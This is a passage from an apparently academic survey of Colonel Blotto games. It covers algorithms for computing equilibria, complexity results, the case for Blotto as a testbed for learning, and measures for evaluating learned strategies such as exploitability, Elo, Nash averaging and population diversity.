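In a zero-sum game, two such learners produce an approximate equilibrium. Suppose the first player's average payoff is v and both players' average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed allocation would have earned the first player more than v + ε on average against the opponent's past choices. Similarly, no fixed allocation by the opponent would have held the first player's average below v − ε. If each player draws an allocation at random from their own past choices, neither can gain more than 2ε on average by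 switching strategies. This guarantee applies to draws from the whole history of play, but the strategies used in the final round may be much worse.

Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule that gives each allocation the weight β^ℓ, where ℓ is the total loss the allocation would have incurred so far and β is a number between 0 and 1. The player then chooses allocations with probability proportional to their weights. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of allocations, so going from 4.6 million allocations to 352 billion less than doubles the number of rounds if the range of payoffs and the tolerance stay the same. But a direct implementation has to store a weight for every allocation.

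Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Equilibria*, showed how to draw from these weights without listing them. Losses add up over battlefields, so the weight of an allocation is a product with one factor per battlefield. Let w_h(s) be the factor for sending s troops to battlefield h, and let f_h(t) be the total weight of all ways to divide t troops among the first h battlefields. Then

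f_h(t) = Σ w_h(s) f_{h−1}(t−s),

where s runs from 0 to t. Once the computer has these totals, it can choose the number of troops for one battlefield at a time. It gives each number a probability proportional to its own factor multiplied by the total weight of all ways to place the remaining troops.

Before the first round of the five-troop game, every weight is 1, so each total is the number of allocations it includes. Six of the 21 allocations send nothing to a given battlefield, five send one troop there, and so on down to a single allocation that sends all five. So the computer chooses 0 with probability 6/21, 1 with probability 5/21, and 5 with probability 1/21. In later rounds, the same procedure gives higher probabilities to numbers that would have done well in earlier rounds.

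For very large budgets, Beaglehole and colleagues also approximate the totals. Extra troops never turn a win into a loss, so the totals rise steadily with the number of troops, and a staircase with relatively few steps describes them well. With n troops, k battlefields and a maximum reward of L, the time needed to find an equilibrium with tolerance ε is then roughly proportional to

L⁷ k⁴ (log n)⁴ / ε⁶.

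Doubling the number of troops hardly changes the running time, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 64. When n is at most about k², a version without the staircase takes time proportional to n k² L² / ε², so halving the tolerance only multiplies the time by four. Both running times omit constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the result is, with high probability, an approximate Nash equilibrium. The payoff again has to be a sum over battlefields. With more players, or payoffs that aren't zero-sum, the method guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over all players' allocations in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed allocation instead. Because the players' allocations may be correlated, this need not be a Nash equilibrium.

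### When each battlefield has its own game

*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2026) extends both approaches to contests in which players make further decisions after sending their troops. Each battlefield has a small zero-sum game whose payoffs depend on how many troops each side sent there. For instance, a political party first divides its money among states and then decides how to spend it in each one.

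If the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each battlefield and troops come in whole units, an equilibrium always exists, and the graph of paths can still be used. The program adds variables for the probability that a player sends a given number of troops to a given battlefield and then takes a given action there.

Afiouni and colleagues compared a commercial linear programming solver with a no-regret method called Regret Matching Plus. In their test game, a player's chance of winning a battlefield equals that player's share of the troops there, and each side can double the stakes.

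| Battlefields | Troops | Linear program | Regret Matching Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 against 50 | 91 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 35 | 125 against 70 | 80 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 40 | 150 against 100 | 90 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50 | 200 against 100 | no solution after 7 hours | 2 hours 38 minutes |

On some of the larger games, the solver ran out of memory or had numerical problems. Part of the learning method's advantage comes from accepting an approximate answer. It stopped once the two players' possible gains from switching strategies added up to less than 0.002, on a scale where the battlefields' values sum to 1.

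Afiouni and colleagues also studied a rule under which the payoff is the expected result on the worst battlefield. With this rule, the game may have no equilibrium even when troops come in whole units. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply, because a mixed strategy's payoff is now the minimum of several averages, which need not equal the average payoff of its separate allocations. If only one player has troops to allocate, as when a defender guards several sites, an equilibrium exists and a linear program can find it.

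### Majority scoring

All the fast methods so far add up results battlefield by battlefield. They don't account for which battlefields a player tends to win together, so they don't work for majority scoring.

*Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2019) studies how to maximise the probability of winning battlefields worth at least some total u. Majority scoring is a special case of this goal. In a United States presidential election, u is 270 electoral votes. Some of the same researchers had earlier found a polynomial-time method for this goal, but the probability it guaranteed could be lower than the best possible by a logarithmic factor.

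The 2019 paper limits the player, but not the opponent, to a small, fixed number of allocations. This limit is also useful when every allocation is costly to prepare. One of the paper's examples has three battlefields worth 5 each and one worth 10. The player has four troops and the opponent has six. The player loses all ties and wants to win battlefields worth at least 10 in total.

| Probability | Worth 5 | Worth 5 | Worth 5 | Worth 10 |
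|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To stop the first allocation, the opponent has to put four troops on the last battlefield. The other two troops can stop only one of the three remaining allocations. If the opponent instead stops all three by sending two troops to each small battlefield, the first allocation succeeds. Either way, the player reaches 10 with probability at least 2/5. A computer search showed that no four allocations played with equal probability can guarantee a probability above 1/4.

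Behnezhad and colleagues give polynomial-time methods that, for any fixed limit on the number of allocations, come as close as desired to the best strategy within that limit. The methods cover both the probability of reaching a total and ordinary count scoring. A strategy without the limit might do better, so the result may not be close to an equilibrium.

If the payoff can be any function of the two complete allocations, computing the best guarantee is provably complete for exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can solve every game of that kind. Majority scoring is a special case, and the proof doesn't show whether it is equally hard. For small majority games, the full linear program still gives an exact answer.

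### Divisible troops

*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) shows that rounding divisible troops to a grid and solving the resulting whole-number game can fail, however fine the grid is. In the paper's example, players with budgets of 1 and 2/3 compete for two equally valuable battlefields. The grid game has an exact equilibrium in which the weaker player wins a third of the total value, but that player can raise this to 5/12 by using an allocation that lies between grid points.

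The gain comes from winning two near-ties at once. On the grid, the weaker player would have to outbid the opponent by a full step on each battlefield, and its budget is one step too small to do both. Off the grid, it can win both by outbidding the opponent by half a step on each, which fits within the budget. A test that used only grid allocations would therefore miss this weakness.

Bichler and Ghosh give a method that avoids the problem under count scoring, for any two budgets and any battlefield values that are the same for both players. Its guarantee holds against every divisible allocation, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the game and 1/ε. If no battlefield's share of the total value exceeds half the ratio of the smaller budget to the larger, they can compute an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of battlefields. For 100 troops against 60,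 this condition requires that no battlefield hold more than 30% of the total value.

### Where computation becomes hard

The efficient methods for finding exact or approximate Nash equilibria rely on there being two players with opposed interests. Without that condition, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in many versions of the game, which means it is at least as hard as finding one in any two-player game given by a payoff table. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that problem. These games still have equilibria, because each has a finite number of players and allocations.

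*The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, September 2026) and *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, October 2026) mark out much of the boundary. Both consider games in which troops cannot be divided and payoffs add up over battlefields. In the table, "own values" means that players may value the same battlefield differently.

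| Players | Payoffs | Equilibrium sought | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Not zero-sum, with only two battlefields | Approximate, with a tolerance that shrinks as the game grows | PPAD-hard | Pollatos and Kontogiannis |
| Five | Own values, ties split equally | Approximate, with a tolerance that shrinks as the game grows | PPAD-hard | Pollatos and Kontogiannis |
| Many, with three troops each | Own values, ties split equally | Approximate, with a tolerance proportional to 1 / number of players | PPAD-hard | Bichler and Ghosh |
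| Many, with one troop each | Shared values, ties split unequally | Approximate, with a fixed tolerance | PPAD-hard | Bichler and Ghosh |
| Any number, with one troop each | Own values, ties split equally | Exact, without randomising | Polynomial time | Bichler and Ghosh |
| Any number | Own values, full value to everyone tied for first | Exact, without randomising | Polynomial time | Pollatos and Kontogiannis |

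The two-player result holds even if sending more troops to a battlefield never hurts the sender or helps the opponent, and a player's payoff there takes at most four values for any fixed number of opposing troops. With more battlefields, it holds even with two values. Approximate equilibria become easy to compute if the sum of the two players' payoffs has a sufficiently simple structure. Zero-sum games are the simplest case.

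Players with three troops each don't have very many allocations, so the difficulty comes from the interaction among many players. Bichler and Ghosh show that computing an equilibrium to within a fixed tolerance is also hard in this case under a stricter definition, which requires every allocation a player uses to be nearly a best response. They leave open the case of two troops each. The five-player proof doesn't cover three or four players or rule out a fast method for a fixed tolerance such as 0.01.

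## Why researchers test learning on this game

Computers can solve many versions of Blotto exactly. Researchers train programs on the game because they can compare the learned strategy with a known answer.

### The case for Blotto

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, wanted to train agents for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone writes orders for their units and reveals them at the same time. They estimate that a single turn allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations of legal orders. Training takes a long time, and the game is far too large for anyone to compute an exact best response. They therefore studied parts of their method on a version of Blotto with several players and majority scoring, and gave four reasons for choosing it:

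- The number of actions grows combinatorially, as in Diplomacy. Ten troops on five battlefields already have 1,001 possible allocations.
- Players move simultaneously, so they have to randomise. This is hard for standard learning methods, because a best response is usually a single fixed action.
- Earlier studies had recorded how people play the game.
- Small versions allow researchers to compute the exact distance to an equilibrium, and so to see how each change in a method affects its progress.

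The exact comparison is the most valuable of these, since many other games with huge numbers of simultaneous moves have no known answer to check against. It means less with more than two players because, as Anthony and colleagues note, the worst-case guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, being close to equilibrium only means that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

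Paarporn and Marden make a different case to control engineers. They argue that specialists in cybersecurity, advertising and elections each built their own models of the same problem and kept rediscovering the same results. They think engineers have neglected Blotto because it is hard to analyse. Each player has infinitely many strategies when troops are divisible, compared with two in the prisoner's dilemma. Engineers also already look for the kind of worst-case guarantee that an equilibrium strategy provides.

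Researchers can adapt the rules to an application and still have a known answer to test against. In one variant of General Lotto, a defender loses if the attacker takes any site. With equal budgets and five sites, the defender holds them all with probability 1/10 in equilibrium, the same as in an ordinary contest against an attacker with five times the budget. A researcher could compare a trained defender's success rate with that probability. Paarporn and Marden see learning as a promising way to deal with opponents whose behaviour is unknown or changing, but they argue that Blotto models real contests well, which doesn't imply that a program that learns Blotto will learn other games.

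### What a rating leaves out

Loops like the one formed by (3,0,2), (2,2,1) and (0,1,4) in the five-troop game make it hard to say whether a strategy has improved. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate them from ordinary differences in strength. A zero-sum game is symmetric if both players have the same strategies and swapping them reverses the payoff. If φ(v,w) is the payoff of strategy v against strategy w, any such game can be written as

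φ(v,w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v,w).

Here f(v) is a rating, equal to v's average payoff against all the strategies under study. The difference f(v) − f(w) is the transitive part of the game, and the cyclic part, c(v,w), is the remainder of v's payoff against w. The cyclic part averages zero over all opponents for each strategy, so a strategy whose payoff is higher than the rating difference against some opponents must have a lower one against others.

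If the cyclic part is zero everywhere, the strategy with the highest rating is the best choice against every opponent. A learner can then find it by training against any fixed opponent. But in rock-paper-scissors, all the ratings are zero and the cyclic part is the whole game. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the performance of an individual strategy is meaningless in a purely cyclic game.

The Elo system, which is widely used in chess, also gives each player a single rating. It predicts that v beats w with probability

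P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

where f now stands for the Elo rating and α sets the scale. This formula cannot represent a loop. If A has a higher rating than B, and B has a higher rating than C, then it must favour A over C.

The five-troop game shows how misleading this can be. The table gives each allocation's average payoff against all 21 allocations, and then against the 12 left after removing the two weakest shapes.

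| Shape | Orderings | Average against all 21 | Average against the remaining 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2,1) | 3 | +0.29 | −0.08 |
| (3,1,1) | 3 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| (3,2,0) | 6 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| (4,1,0) | 6 | −0.10 | removed |
| (5,0,0) | 3 | −0.48 | removed |

Against the full set, (2,2,1) has the highest rating and (3,2,0) the third highest. Yet randomly shuffling (3,2,0) across the battlefields is an equilibrium strategy, and it beats (2,2,1) on average. The ratings predict that (2,2,1) will score +0.19 against (3,0,2), but it always loses, scoring −1, so the cyclic part is −1.19. Over all pairs of allocations, the transitive part accounts for 23% of the variation in results, measured by squared payoffs, and the cyclic part accounts for the other 77%.

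The high rating of (2,2,1) comes from beating weak opponents. Without them, (3,2,0) moves to the top and (2,2,1) drops to joint last. In a purely transitive game, removing opponents could never change the order. Elo has the same weakness here, because ratings fitted to a round-robin tournament rank strategies in the same order as their average scores.

A large cyclic part doesn't always mean there are loops. Suppose A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. Their average payoffs, counting a draw against oneself, are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The ratings predict that A will score 2/3 against B, but it scores 1, so the cyclic part is 1/3 even though the order is clear. Counting loops directly is therefore useful too. The five-troop game has 58 sets of three allocations that beat one another in a circle.

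Loops can also stay hidden when some strategies are missing. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper would misjudge the game, because a strategy that looks inferior may be part of a loop that nobody has fully observed.

### Sorting strategies into clusters

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, introduced a way to rank groups of strategies instead of individual ones. They call it Nash clustering:

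1. Find an equilibrium of the game, and put every strategy it uses into the first cluster.
2. Remove those strategies and find an equilibrium of the game that is left. The strategies it uses form the second cluster.
3. Repeat until no strategies remain.

If there are several equilibria, they take the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. They prove that an earlier cluster never does worse than a later one if each side mixes optimally within its own cluster. A single strategy from the earlier cluster may still lose to one from a later cluster.

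In the five-troop game, the first cluster consists of the six orderings of (3,2,0) and the three of (3,1,1). The second contains the three orderings of (2,2,1), the third the six of (4,1,0), and the last the three of (5,0,0). The allocation with the highest rating, (2,2,1), is therefore only in the second cluster, although it beats (1,1,3) from the first.

### Spinning tops

Czarnecki and colleagues used the clusters to draw the shape of a game, with stronger clusters higher up and larger clusters wider. They predicted that games people enjoy would look like a spinning top, with very few extremely bad strategies at the bottom, many mediocre ones in the middle that beat one another in loops, and few styles of play at the top.

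Researchers tested this prediction on nine games: Hex, two sizes each of Go and Quoridor, tic-tac-toe and a reversed version of it, Connect Four, and the video game StarCraft II. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so they sampled about 1,000 players for each board game. These players were search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and some tried to lose. For StarCraft II, the researchers used about 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, a program built to play the game. All nine games had the predicted shape.

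In Colonel Blotto, the clusters of strategies kept growing towards the top of the skill range instead of shrinking. The game tested had ten troops, five battlefields and count scoring, so it was small enough to include every allocation in the analysis. Czarnecki and colleagues report similar results for other sizes. They attribute the growth to the battlefields being interchangeable, which means a player who wants to be safe has to play every ordering of an allocation with equal probability.

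That explanation is too strong, since the safe mixture of (3,2,0), (2,0,3) and (0,3,2) in the five-troop game uses only three of the six orderings. The equilibrium with the highest entropy includes every allocation that appears in any equilibrium, which makes the top cluster as wide as possible. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may make the tops look wider than necessary. With smaller equilibria, one can sort all 21 allocations into clusters of at most three, so the top is no longer wide.

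Two of their other examples also complicate the contrast. When they added random noise to the results of a perfectly transitive game, its clusters grew towards the top too, so this shape can arise without deep strategic loops. Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game, had a shape similar to Blotto's even though it has hidden cards and players take turns, so the pattern isn't confined to games with a single simultaneous move.

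Real games also contain loops. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has one of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Players in this loop use harmless early moves as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose on purpose according to a list. Blotto players can't signal this way because they each move only once, at the same time. The strategies in the Go loop are also mediocre, whereas in Blotto even the best allocations form loops.

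Czarnecki and colleagues show that if a training population includes a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. In a game shaped like a spinning top, strong agents therefore need fewer different opponents to keep improving, but they need more if the clusters widen towards the top.

### Blotto on a map of games

In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020), Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues compared games by drawing each one as a network. Each strategy is a point, with arrows leading to the strategies that beat it. They then calculated how much time a population would spend at each point in the long run if it usually followed the arrows but occasionally moved against them.

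The researchers summarised each network with twelve numbers. One measures how evenly the population divides its time, and another counts loops of three strategies. The other ten are the mean, median, standard deviation and two measures of shape, calculated once for the number of arrows into each point and once for the number out. The researchers then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce the twelve numbers to two coordinates on a map.

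All the versions of Blotto on the map, from five troops on three battlefields to ten troops on five, were close together. They were on the cyclic side, along with rock-paper-scissors and away from games with a strong transitive part. This supports using small versions as stand-ins for somewhat larger ones, but the largest version on the map had only about 1,000 allocations.

The arrows record which strategy does better, not by how much, so the map can't distinguish count scoring from majority scoring.

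The features are also related to how hard a game is to solve. Omidshafiei and colleagues solved each game with Double Oracle, a method that starts with one strategy and keeps adding best responses until it reaches an equilibrium. Games with more loops of three, or with a more evenly divided population, tended to need more rounds of Double Oracle for their size.

The results of both studies depend on which strategies the researchers included. Omidshafiei and colleagues found no cycles when they compared seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo, but a broad sample of players for Go on a 3×3 board had a strongly cyclic structure. The two studies also share three authors and a sampling method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

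### Would success carry over?

Czarnecki and colleagues doubt that games like Blotto pose the right problems for developing AI methods for real-world games. Most obviously, Blotto doesn't test planning. In Diplomacy, an agent has to judge how good a position is before the game ends, and Anthony and colleagues trained a neural network to do this. They could use the exact payoff in their Blotto experiments, so those experiments didn't test the network. Basic Blotto also has no hidden cards or positions to infer. In the version with several players, it is hard to attack a particular opponent, while most attacks in Diplomacy have a specific target.

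Players in a single game also have no way to learn about each other. Czarnecki and colleagues observe that people who compete at rock-paper-scissors play repeated rounds, often against opponents whose habits they know. To test whether a Blotto player reasons well about others, a researcher has to provide similar information by repeating the game or describing the likely opponents.

Good actions are also easier to find in Blotto than in Diplomacy. Anthony and colleagues note that Blotto equilibria tend to cover much of the strategy space, whereas many actions in Diplomacy are weak. In the five-troop game, nine of the 21 allocations belong to some equilibrium. A player who chooses among all 21 with equal probability loses only 0.29 points per game on average to the best possible reply, while a player who uses the same allocation every game loses a full point. An untrained program can therefore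 look fairly hard to exploit, and a trained one should at least do better than this random player.

Much of the remaining difficulty can come from the order of the battlefields. If both players in the five-troop game shuffle their troop numbers at random, they only have to choose among five shapes. All 58 loops disappear, and (3,2,0) never loses on average to another shape. A designer who builds shuffling into a program has therefore already solved most of this small game. Shuffling helps less in larger games. With 100 troops on five battlefields, a player who shuffles (0,10,20,30,40) loses to one who shuffles (1,11,21,31,36), by 2.2 battlefields to 2.8 on average. Giving the battlefields different values also makes simple shuffling unsafe in general.

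Under count scoring, the game can be a useful test even when it is very large, because best responses are easy to compute and researchers can use them to measure a strategy's weaknesses. Many of the studies use majority scoring, however, where exact checks are mostly limited to small games that may not need learning.

A failure in Blotto is easier to interpret than a success. If a training method keeps cycling among 21 allocations, poor planning or missing information can't be the cause, because the game requires no planning and the only hidden information is the opponent's choice. Success shows that a method can learn to randomise, which poker and Diplomacy also require, but the method may still fail at everything else those games require.

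## How a learned strategy is measured

The standard measure of how safe a strategy is against an informed opponent is its exploitability. Let V be the value of the game to the player using a mixed strategy p, and let U(p,y) be that player's average payoff when the opponent replies with allocation y. Then

exploitability of p = V − min U(p,y),

where the minimum runs over every allocation the opponent could choose.

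The five-troop game has a value of zero, so a strategy's exploitability is the highest average score that any allocation earns against it. A player who always chooses (2,2,1) loses every game to (3,0,2), so the exploitability is 1, the largest possible. If the player randomly shuffles the three numbers, the opponent no longer knows which battlefield has only one troop. The best reply, (3,2,0), beats one of the three orderings and draws with the other two, so the exploitability falls to 1/3. Shuffling (3,2,0) instead is an equilibrium strategy, so its exploitability is 0.

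Published figures use different scales. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) averages the two players' possible gains from switching strategies. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds them, as do Anthony and colleagues, who call the sum NashConv. If both players shuffle (2,2,1) across the battlefields, the average is 1/3 and the sum is 2/3.

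### Why the test opponent matters

Many tests measure the average score against chosen opponents instead. Suppose the test opponent picks one of the 21 allocations with equal probability.

| Strategy | Average against the random opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always (2,2,1) | 6/21 | 1 |
| (2,2,1), shuffled | 6/21 | 1/3 |
| (2,2,1) or (3,1,1) by coin toss, shuffled | 5/21 | 1/6 |
| (3,2,0) or (3,1,1) by coin toss, shuffled | 3/21 | 0 |
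| (3,2,0), shuffled | 2/21 | 0 |
| All 21 allocations equally often | 0 | 6/21 |

The highest possible score in this test is 6/21, and only the orderings of (2,2,1) reach it. A learner trained on random opponents will therefore move towards (2,2,1). If it starts from the shuffled (3,2,0) and settles on one ordering of (2,2,1), its test score triples while its exploitability rises from 0 to 1. Shuffling (2,2,1) would reduce that exploitability by two thirds without lowering the test score, but the learner has no reason to shuffle because doing so wouldn't raise the score either.

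The test score also doesn't show whether a player reasoned about the opponent. Someone who picks (2,2,1) because it looks balanced earns the same 6/21 as someone who worked out the best response.

### Winning more or risking less

It can still make sense to choose (2,2,1). Suppose a share w of opponents know the player's mixture and reply as well as possible, while the rest choose at random. The player's average is then

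(1 − w) × score against the random opponent − w × exploitability.

If w is below 2/9, the shuffled (2,2,1) is the best strategy. Between 2/9 and 4/11, the best is the coin toss between (2,2,1) and (3,1,1). Above 4/11, the best is the coin toss between (3,2,0) and (3,1,1), which is an equilibrium strategy. A contestant who will face a crowd of beginners once has good reason to exploit them, while a defender has good reason to be unexploitable if an attacker can study the defender's routine for months.

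*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) illustrates exploitation with an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If those frequencies continue, always playing scissors earns an average of 0.35 points per round, while equilibrium play averages zero. But an opponent who notices this can switch to rock and win every round.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, argue that a good agent should do well on both measures. They tested agents against 43 programs, mostly from two competitions in the early 2000s, in matches of 1,000 rounds. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited but averages zero. Greenberg, which won the second competition, averaged 288 points per match against the 43 programs, and none of them beat it by more than about 4 points on average.

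Greenberg could do both because it had a record of its opponents' earlier moves. A player in a single game of Blotto has no such record and has to decide in advance how much risk to accept. Lanctot and colleagues combine the two measures by subtracting an estimate of exploitability from the average return, which gives the measures equal weight. They note that other settings may call for different weights.

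### Round-robin scores

In a round robin, every entry plays every other entry. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran three such tournaments, in which each entry divided up to 100 campaign trips among nine states. They scored each entry as

S = W + T/2,

where W is the number of matches won and T the number tied. This is the right measure for a contestant who wants to win that tournament, but it gives no information about opponents who didn't enter.

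Every entry was a single allocation, which an opponent who knew it could always beat. The five weakest states in any allocation hold at most 55 trips in total, so the opponent can win all five with 60. Every entry is therefore maximally exploitable, and the ranking depends entirely on the opponent pool.

The first tournament had 205 entries from people. The third had 207 from people and 207 from language models. One allocation, (4,13,3,17,21,3,21,5,13), won the first tournament and placed fourth in the third. Results changed more for some types of allocation. In the first tournament, people's entries with more than 11 trips in exactly four states won 4.76 states per match on average, and those with more than 11 in seven states won 4.47. In the third, the order reversed, with averages of 4.54 and 5.58. People could change their entries between tournaments, but Dagaev and colleagues found little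 change.

Those averages count states, whereas the tournament ranking counted matches. In the third tournament, people's entries with seven strong states won an average of 5.58 states, compared with 4.86 for those with five. Yet all of the top ten entries had exactly five strong states, partly because such entries were far more common, but also because winning seven states in a match counted no more than winning five.

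A weak pool of opponents can also hide progress. Anthony and colleagues tested their Diplomacy agents during training against DipNet, an earlier program that imitates human players. The agents soon beat it and their scores levelled off, but the same agents' scores kept rising against a mixture of 15 stronger trained agents.

### Skill ratings

Ratings are useful when players have faced different opponents or played different numbers of games. TrueSkill describes each player's skill by a normal distribution, whose mean is the estimated skill and whose standard deviation is the uncertainty. After each match, it updates both players' distributions, and changes them more if the result was surprising. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition for language-model agents that included Blotto, in which every agent started with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3.

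As with Elo, a single skill number can't represent a loop, so the ranking depends on who takes part. If (2,2,1), (3,0,2) and (0,1,4) each play the other two once, each wins once and loses once. If two more copies of (0,1,4) enter, (2,2,1) has three wins and one loss, while (3,0,2) has one win and three losses. Their ratings then differ, although neither strategy has changed. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) makes the same point with a rock player whose Elo rating rises when more scissors players join.

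*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging as a remedy. This method finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to the pool, then rates each strategy by its average payoff against that equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. With three copies of (0,1,4), the equilibrium still gives that allocation a total probability of 1/3, split among the copies, so all the ratings stay at zero. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that a multi-dimensional version of Elo can represent loops, but that people can still manipulate its ratings by adding copies.

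New strategies still change the ratings. If (1,2,2) is added to the loop, the equilibrium splits its probability equally between (1,2,2) and (3,0,2), and the rating of (2,2,1) drops from 0 to −1/2. Nash averaging also discards information that a contestant may want. If most people in a tournament play (0,1,4), then (2,2,1) is a good entry, but a rating that ignores how common each strategy is won't show this.

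In some competitions, ratings also reflect how well an agent follows the rules. In the final stage of the MINDGAMES competition, 8.5% of Blotto games ended because of an invalid move. These errors had little effect on the ratings of the three leading small-model agents, which made none in 446 games and gained from an opponent's error in only six. For later comparisons, the organisers provide three reference agents with frozen ratings, and a new agent plays at least 30 Blotto games against them. A fixed pool makes results from different years comparable, but developers can tune an agent to beat those three opponents. One team in the original competition reported that its agents had overfitted to particular Blotto allocations.

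### Comparing populations

Some training methods produce a population of strategies instead of a single one. To compare two populations P and Q, Balduzzi and colleagues build a payoff table with the members of P as rows and the members of Q as columns, a kind of empirical game. They then find an equilibrium (p,q) of that table and define the relative population performance as its value:

v(P,Q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x,y),

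where φ(x,y) is the payoff of x against y. A positive number means that P comes out ahead when each side mixes its own members as well as possible. Copies make no difference, and adding a strategy to P never lowers its performance against any Q.

Relative performance can miss a serious weakness in one population if the other has no member that exploits it. Let P contain (3,2,0), (2,0,3) and (0,3,2), and let Q contain only (3,0,2). All three members of P draw with (3,0,2), so the relative performance is zero. Yet the members of P can be mixed to form an equilibrium strategy, while Q's only strategy has an exploitability of 1. If (0,1,4) is added to P, the relative performance rises to 1, although no equilibrium strategy uses that allocation.

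A population can also use a different mixture against each rival. The loop of (2,2,1), (3,0,2) and (0,1,4) scores 1 against each of its members taken alone, because another member always beats it. No single mixture of the three scores 1 against every member. A high score against several populations therefore doesn't show that one strategy beats them all.

Yao and colleagues avoid depending on a chosen rival by letting the opponent use any possible strategy. Their population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's strategies can reach. In the example, it is 0 for P, even before (0,1,4) is added, and 1 for Q. A player still has to find and use the right mixture to reach that value.

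### Effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues also wanted to measure how many different ways of winning a population contains. Their effective diversity is

d(P) = Σ p(x) p(y) max(φ(x,y), 0),

where p is an equilibrium of the game within the population, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of members. Losses count as zero, and so does any member that the equilibrium doesn't use. If one member beats all the others, the diversity is therefore zero.

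Diversity can differ between populations even when their relative performance is zero. In a loop of three where every win is worth 1, the diversity is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. If every win is worth only 1/2, it is 1/6. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example of two such loops whose relative performance is zero, but the one with more decisive wins is better at punishing an opponent who always plays the same strategy.

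High diversity doesn't imply low exploitability. In the five-troop game, the loop of (2,2,1), (3,0,2) and (0,1,4) has a diversity of 1/3, and so does the loop of (3,2,0), (2,0,3) and (0,3,2). An equal mixture of the first loop's strategies has an exploitability of 1/3, while an equal mixture of the second loop's strategies has an exploitability of zero.

Diversity can fall as a population improves. Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the others by 2/5 of a point. Without the fourth strategy, the population has a diversity of 1/3 and an exploitability of 2/5. Adding it brings both to zero, because the equilibrium then uses only the new strategy.

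Other measures of diversity compare how strategies score against a set of opponents, and Yao and colleagues show that these can mislead too. In their example, one player can use stronger versions of rock, paper and scissors. The stronger scissors scores differently from ordinary scissors only against scissors, which the test opponents never play, so adding it doesn't increase measured diversity. A mixture of the two versions of rock produces a new pattern of scores, so adding it does. But the stronger scissors lets the population guarantee 1/3 of a point per game against any opponent, while the rock mixture leaves the guarantee at 1/5.

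### Searching for a best response

When a game is too large to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly, researchers can estimate it by training an opponent to exploit the strategy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues did this in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) by combining search with reinforcement learning. Their estimates approached the exact values in small games, and in large games the trained opponent learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent, a strong game-playing program trained through self-play.

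Apart from sampling error, searching for an opponent that beats a strategy gives a lower bound on how exploitable the strategy is. Finding such an opponent shows that a weakness exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the opponents tried were too weak. Lanctot and colleagues compared two searches. On average, each program lost by 316 points per match to the strongest opponent already in their collection, and by 420 to the best of eight opponents trained specifically against it.

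Noise can instead make an estimate too high. The random rock-paper-scissors player has a true exploitability of zero, but one set of tests produced an estimate of 9.31 points per match. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the error came partly from taking the highest of many noisy averages. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the best reply from one set of games and measuring its score in a fresh set.

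The Diplomacy agents clearly outperformed earlier programs, but when Anthony and colleagues searched for exploiters, the strongest one won 48% of its games playing alone against six copies of an agent. If all seven players were equally strong, each would win about 14%.

### What a report needs

A reader can't interpret a Blotto score without knowing the scoring rule and the tie rule. *Skill Issue* (2026), which tests language models in several languages, states both. Each player divides exactly 20 units among three fields, equal numbers tie a field, and whoever wins the most fields wins the game. A report also has to explain how it counts tied games. For example, with five units and three fields, (2,2,1) wins 8 games, draws 11 and loses 2 against all 21 possible allocations. Its success rate is 38% if only wins count, 64% if a draw counts as half a win, and 80% if draws are left out.

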